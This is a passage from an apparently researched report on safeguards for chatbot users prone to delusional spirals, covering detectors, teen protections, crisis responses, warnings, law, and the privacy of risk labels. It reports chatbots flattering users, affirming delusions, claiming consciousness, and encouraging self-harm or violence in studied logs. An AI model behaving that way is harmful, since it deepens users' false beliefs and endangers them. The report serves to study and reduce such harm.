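In those simulations, an AI model imitated Reddit users while talking to a chatbot. Delusion-related language increased when the model imitated people who had often posted in forums about psychosis-like experiences, but not when it imitated people who had posted only about other subjects. This suggests that a person's earlier writing could help predict a spiral. However, the model had instructions to stay consistent with the old posts, so the increase may only reflect those instructions. When the chatbot received the software's score before each reply, the delusion-related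 language declined over the conversation. A score can therefore make replies more cautious without anyone having to decide whether the user is ill.

Detectors have also made errors on real conversations. In the logs of 19 people who had been through spirals, Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of flags among ordinary users, who express such thoughts less often. Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only to produce broad statistics or to select messages for people to check. Sharma and colleagues searched Claude conversations for users who treated the chatbot as an authority, but their system also flagged users who instead made Claude call them "Master".

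Missed cases are harder to count, because someone has to read the conversations that the detector passed as safe. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. To estimate how much risk the safety systems missed, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the software's ratings. If reviewers find no missed cases among n conversations, the true rate is probably below 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. For 600 conversations, that limit is 0.5%, or one in 200. A detector that missed a serious case in one of every 1,000 conversations could easily pass this check. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 conversations and find no missed cases.

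Some users will be especially hard to detect because they play down their experiences. In one test scenario from *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a simulated user describes feeling watched as a quirk or "harmless weirdness". Developers can partly avoid this problem by monitoring the chatbot instead of the user. *DelusionEval* tests chatbots this way, using 677 excerpts from real spirals. A reply in which the chatbot claims to be conscious is a warning sign whatever the user's medical history.

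## Safeguards for selected users and for everyone

By late 2026, chatbot companies were combining safeguards for particular groups of users, safeguards triggered by what a user says, and safeguards for everyone. The groups they single out are mostly children. OpenAI and Character.AI both have separate rules for under-18s, but neither has announced any for adults who are poor or have little schooling. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to signs of psychosis in a conversation, but it does not describe a separate version for adults who disclose a psychiatric diagnosis.

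### Rules for teenagers

OpenAI estimates which ChatGPT users are under 18, even when they have given an adult's date of birth. The estimate uses account details and behaviour, such as the usual hours of activity. When the company is unsure of a user's age, it gives them the safer version, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the estimate may also use the general topics a person discusses. Adults mistaken for teenagers can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI acknowledges on the help page that age prediction "is not perfect", but gives no error rate.

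Since August 2026, OpenAI has given users it believes to be under 18 their own version of its chatbot, ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Teenagers also get reminders to take breaks. Parents who link their accounts to a child's can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but they can't read the child's conversations.

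OpenAI justifies this treatment with research on child development, which finds that teenagers differ from adults in how they perceive risk, control impulses and emotions, and respond to their peers. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, writes that teenagers can be particularly vulnerable, though adults also form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. These are good reasons to expect teenagers to be more susceptible, but none of the chatbot experiments described earlier included children. The age limit also fits psychotic illness poorly, because people lose the teenage protections at about the age when bipolar disorder and schizophrenia often begin.

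Character.AI went further in October 2025, announcing that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by November 25 and be limited to two hours a day until then (Fortune, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this would affect about 10% of 20 million users. The company said that regulators and journalists had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If long conversations are risky in themselves, removing sexual or violent content does not remove that risk, and adults may face it too.

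An age limit also has to keep children out. ParentsTogether, a campaign group, objected that Character.AI did not check the ages of people opening new adult accounts. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported similar questions. Neither company's announcements include evidence that its limits have reduced harm.

### Responses to warning signs

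In October 2025 OpenAI announced that, with the help of more than 170 clinicians, it had trained ChatGPT to recognise possible psychosis, mania and unhealthy emotional attachment. It also began to pass some sensitive conversations to safer models. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The retrained ChatGPT's reply treats the fear as serious, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend.

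OpenAI tested the new model on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. Clinicians compared its replies with GPT-4o's, and an automated system compared it with the version of GPT-5 from two months earlier.

| Subject of the conversation | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) | Replies that met OpenAI's standards, earlier and new GPT-5 (automated) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% and 92% |
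| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% and 97% |

The improvement was smaller in the clinicians' ratings than in the automated test. Clinicians saw a 39% fall in undesired replies, whereas in the automated test the share of replies that failed the standards fell from 73% to 8%. The comparisons involve different older models, so the figures need not match, but an automated system that applies a company's own written standards may also miss faults that a clinician would notice. Clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

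Both tests measured replies, not what happened to users. A more careful reply should help, but OpenAI has not shown that fewer people became deluded after the change. *DelusionEval* showed that newer chatbots can still respond in ways typical of spirals.

#### Measures that follow the user over time

A spiral can last for weeks and cover many conversations, none of which looks alarming on its own. OpenAI therefore introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in harm-to-others cases. OpenAI again ran these tests itself, on invented high-risk scenarios.

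According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), adults can also name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert once that person accepts the invitation. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they agree that the danger is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that gives the general reason for concern but no part of the conversation.

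Neither measure covers delusions. OpenAI limited the summaries to self-harm and harm to others, and the alerts to self-harm. Allan Brooks, who spent 300 hours developing a false mathematical theory with ChatGPT, would probably not have triggered either one unless he had also talked about hurting himself or someone else. A family member might have noticed that he was hardly eating or sleeping, but his delusions alone would not have triggered an alert to them.

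Reminders to take breaks would have been more relevant to Brooks. OpenAI shows them during long sessions, and Character.AI introduced a reminder for all users after an hour of chat, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. A reminder can reduce exposure even if it doesn't make a person more sceptical. However, OpenAI's announcements don't say whether people stop when they see one, and someone who believes they are about to save the world has a strong reason to continue.

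#### When someone is in danger

Referring people to a crisis line is the most common response to suicidal thoughts, but chatbots don't do it reliably. In the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user elsewhere after 56% of these messages, and encouraged or helped with self-harm after about 10%. They did worse with the 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. They discouraged violence after 17% of those and encouraged it after a third.

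Most of these conversations were with GPT-4o, and newer models should do better. But many users went through several crises while talking to the chatbot, so Moore and colleagues doubt that giving out a phone number is enough for everyone. They suggest that trained crisis staff could read flagged conversations and join them when a user is in danger. This would be expensive, and strangers would read some very private messages.

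### Changes for every user

The most direct way to protect all users is to train chatbots to flatter less. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 is less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gives over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should also not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusional content in the GPT-5 messages in their logs, but they had too little data to say whether GPT-5 was any better than GPT-4o.

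They also recommend that general-purpose chatbots not claim to be sentient or express romantic or platonic attachment to users. In the logs, such claims seemed to come before other delusions. Some users thought, for example, that a conscious chatbot was helping them make scientific discoveries. OpenAI announced such a rule for teenagers, but all the users in the logs whose ages are known were adults.

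A strict rule would hinder fiction writing, since a novelist may want a chatbot to speak as a robot in love. Moore and colleagues reply that one person in their study began by writing fiction and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. A chatbot could still write such a character's lines and, when a user seems unsure, make clear that the character is invented.

#### A short warning before the conversation

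Warnings have the best experimental evidence of any of these measures. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two randomised trials of a one-paragraph warning, with 3,208 Americans in total. The warning explained that chatbots can sound persuasive without being accurate or balanced, that they make honest mistakes, and that someone can "prompt" them to manipulate people by presenting one side of an issue.

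Participants first answered questions about their opinion on a political subject, and some then read the warning. Everyone had at least three exchanges with a chatbot instructed to change their opinion, then answered the questions again. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

| | First trial | Second trial |
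|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,992 | 1,216 |
| Chatbot | GPT-4.1 | Grok 4.5 |
| Subject | Housing, including a choice between two charities for a $100 donation | One of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage |
| Effect of the general warning on opinion change (100-point scale) | −1.8 points (95% interval −2.9 to −0.7) | −3.2 points (−6.5 to 0.0) |
| Effect when people also learned which side the chatbot would take | Not tested | −3.5 points (−6.9 to −0.1) |

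The general warning's effect fell just short of statistical significance in the second trial (p = 0.053). Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference, so a company could give a useful warning without knowing which side that was. When Orchinik and Rand combined the two trials, warnings reduced opinion change by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

The reduction looks smaller when measured in points. The combined estimate was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average 8.42 points that people moved when they saw no warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the percentage method probably gives more weight to those on which the unwarned group moved a lot. Where that movement happened by chance, the warning will look more effective than it was. But people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, so part of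 the 8.42 points may not be persuasion, and the warning may have prevented a larger share of the real persuasion. The 8.42 average is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

Trust in AI in general fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The data are also consistent with a fall of up to 2.35 points, so the warning may have made people slightly more suspicious of all chatbots. If so, it could also make chatbots that correct false beliefs less effective. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people became better at telling good advice from bad.

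They caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, because political questions usually have reasonable arguments on both sides. The warning also describes a chatbot that someone has instructed to persuade, so a user in a delusional spiral, whose chatbot agrees with everything, may not recognise the description. People in the trials read the warning minutes before they answered the final questions, whereas someone who sees it every day for a month will probably stop reading it.

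A warning about flattery might fit better, since knowing about sycophancy protected Chandra and colleagues' simulated users and a reminder about hidden evidence helped Enke's participants. However, nobody in these studies was already attached to a theory. Orchinik and Rand do not report whether the warning helped less educated or poorer people as much as others, which matters because people have to read a paragraph of text to benefit from it.

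A developer can also change the chatbot itself without requiring users to do anything. For example, the developer can instruct it to use only accurate claims, an instruction that Costello and colleagues tested.

### How the law defines vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. The Act's preamble gives living in extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority as examples of such situations. The ban applies when the system significantly distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, even if the company did not intend to distort it.

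This list covers disadvantage, old age and many psychiatric illnesses, but mostly leaves out situational vulnerability. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban exclude loneliness and other states that anyone can experience, though they say these may fall under Article 5(1)(a), which bans harmful manipulation and deception whoever the target is. Ordinary sycophancy may escape both bans. A chatbot that flatters everyone does not obviously exploit anyone's poverty or age, and a company that never meant its model to flatter users could deny using a "purposefully manipulative" technique.

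Consumer law works similarly. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, courts normally ask how a practice would affect an average consumer, defined as reasonably well informed, observant and careful. They use a different standard if the practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", and the trader could have foreseen this. Credulity is close to susceptibility as defined at the start, but courts can learn little from research on fraud and misinformation about how to identify a credulous group.

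Natali Helberger and colleagues criticised this approach in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022). They argued that vulnerability in digital markets comes from the relationship between a consumer and a company. The company designs the environment in which people make choices, collects data on their behaviour and can adjust the environment until it has the effect the company wants. A careful, well-educated person is therefore vulnerable too, and the law should not protect only a few weak groups.

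Even if everyone is vulnerable, the term can still help to decide who needs protection most, because people exposed to the same danger can differ in how likely they are to come to harm. Helberger and colleagues' account also fits some of the evidence on chatbots better than a list of vulnerable groups does. For example, Sharma and colleagues found a link between harm and emotional attachment to Claude.

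#### American state laws

American states have mostly regulated chatbots rather than their users, with extra rules for children. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to remind all users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires companies to publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

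A reminder that the chatbot is not human would do little to help many people in the chat logs, because they knew they were talking to an AI and believed it had become conscious. Neither law deals specifically with delusions.

AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that more chatbot safety laws will take effect in several states on January 1, 2027. In December 2025, as Moore and colleagues mention, 42 state attorneys general also wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards for all users against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

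### Reasons to single people out

Separate safeguards are easiest to justify for children, because adults routinely make decisions for them and an adult whom a company mistakes for a child can correct the error. OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that when its principles conflict, it puts "teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom", an order of priorities few people would accept for adults.

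For people with a psychotic illness, the argument for targeted safeguards depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. A false belief that an ordinary user forgets within a week could contribute to a relapse, a hospital stay and the loss of a job. Østergaard advises people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia to be careful with chatbots. A doctor can give this targeted advice without sharing any patient information with a technology company. A psychiatrist can also ask about sleep and medication, and explain why a particular patient should avoid talking to a chatbot at night.

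Some protections are also too expensive or too restrictive to give to everyone. OpenAI cannot have trained staff read a billion people's conversations. Ending open-ended chat for all of Character.AI's users would have removed the service's main attraction, and most of those users presumably came to no harm. A company has to choose who gets such measures, but it can base that choice on what is happening in a conversation, as OpenAI does before its staff review a possible Trusted Contact alert.

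Even if poor people are no more susceptible than others, a false belief, like a fraud, can do them more harm because they have less to fall back on. This is a strong reason to care about what happens to poorer users, but a company does not need to identify them. A chatbot can respond whenever any user plans a dangerous step, such as resigning, borrowing money or stopping medication. Banks and shops already prevent some scam losses this way.

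### Reasons not to

Targeting by background would miss many of the people who come to harm, as the calculations in the previous section showed. A targeted measure may still be worthwhile for the people it reaches, even if it misses most others, as long as it does not replace protection for everyone else.

Finding vulnerable adults would also require companies to collect or infer very sensitive information, which could be sold if a company went bankrupt. In its October 2026 bankruptcy, Character.AI planned to auction its platform together with the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belonged to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the data included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Some users had discussed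 self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists.

*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the proposed sale terms did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Character.AI then announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would receive no accounts or data from under-18s. Adults' information will transfer with the platform if the court approves the sale. A score that a company created to protect a user can therefore pass to a new owner the user did not choose.

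Companies could reduce this danger by deleting such information quickly. OpenAI says it keeps safety summaries only for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Persona, the company that checks ages for ChatGPT, deletes selfies and identity documents within seven days. These rules make inference less intrusive, but users have to trust companies to follow them, even in bankruptcy.

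A label can cause harm even if it never leaves the company. Moore and colleagues cite earlier research in which chatbots expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models gave worse answers to users described as less educated, so a label meant to protect users might worsen the answers they get. People who expect such treatment may hide their symptoms, and then no one can respond to them, including the chatbot. Training and testing could reduce the difference in treatment, but developers would have to check for it in every new model.

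Restrictions on adults are also paternalistic. A woman with well-controlled schizophrenia who uses a chatbot to write computer programs could reasonably resent getting a more limited version than her colleagues. Universal safeguards restrict people too, and someone who enjoys lavish praise may object to losing it. But they apply to everyone equally, and a more honest chatbot can still answer the same questions. Letting the woman choose the limited version herself would also remove most of the objection to it.

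Finally, protecting only "vulnerable" users could make other people feel safer than they are. An accountant with no psychiatric history who reads that chatbots are dangerous for people with psychosis may conclude that the warning is for someone else. Research on the bias blind spot suggests that cognitively able people are at least as inclined as others to think this way. It is unknown whether targeted warnings make other users less careful, but an experiment like Orchinik and Rand's could test this. One group would read a warning for everyone, another would read a warning for people with mental illness, and researchers would compare how much a chatbot changed healthy participants' beliefs in each group.

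### Combining protection for everyone with extra help

The arguments on each side apply to different measures, so a company can use both kinds of safeguard. It could give every user a chatbot that rarely flatters, does not claim to be conscious and gives equally accurate answers to everyone. It could also add stronger measures when a conversation becomes dangerous, keep separate rules for children, and offer further help to adults who want it.

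Protecting everyone need not make ordinary conversations worse. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without them. Reducing flattery may be less popular, because users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave many of the risky conversations better than average ratings. A company that judges its models mainly by such ratings will find it hard to keep flattery low, so some of the protection may need legal backing.

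If users can choose safeguards for themselves, no one has to guess who is ill. Trusted Contact already works this way, since any adult can use it without giving a reason. OpenAI could also offer adults the quiet hours it now offers parents. Someone with bipolar disorder might block the chatbot from midnight to seven, because lost sleep can set off a manic episode. Similarly, psychiatric patients can write advance directives while they are well, stating how they want to be treated if they become ill again.

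Voluntary measures work only if people see the need for them beforehand. A person who has never been ill is unlikely to name a contact, and a person in the middle of a spiral may think the contact is part of a conspiracy. Voluntary help is therefore most useful to people who have already had an episode. For example, the American woman who believed she could talk to her dead brother could have asked a relative, after her first hospital stay, to watch for signs of another episode. Trusted Contact would have alerted that relative only if she had talked about harming herself, so OpenAI would have to extend it to delusions to help in a case like hers.
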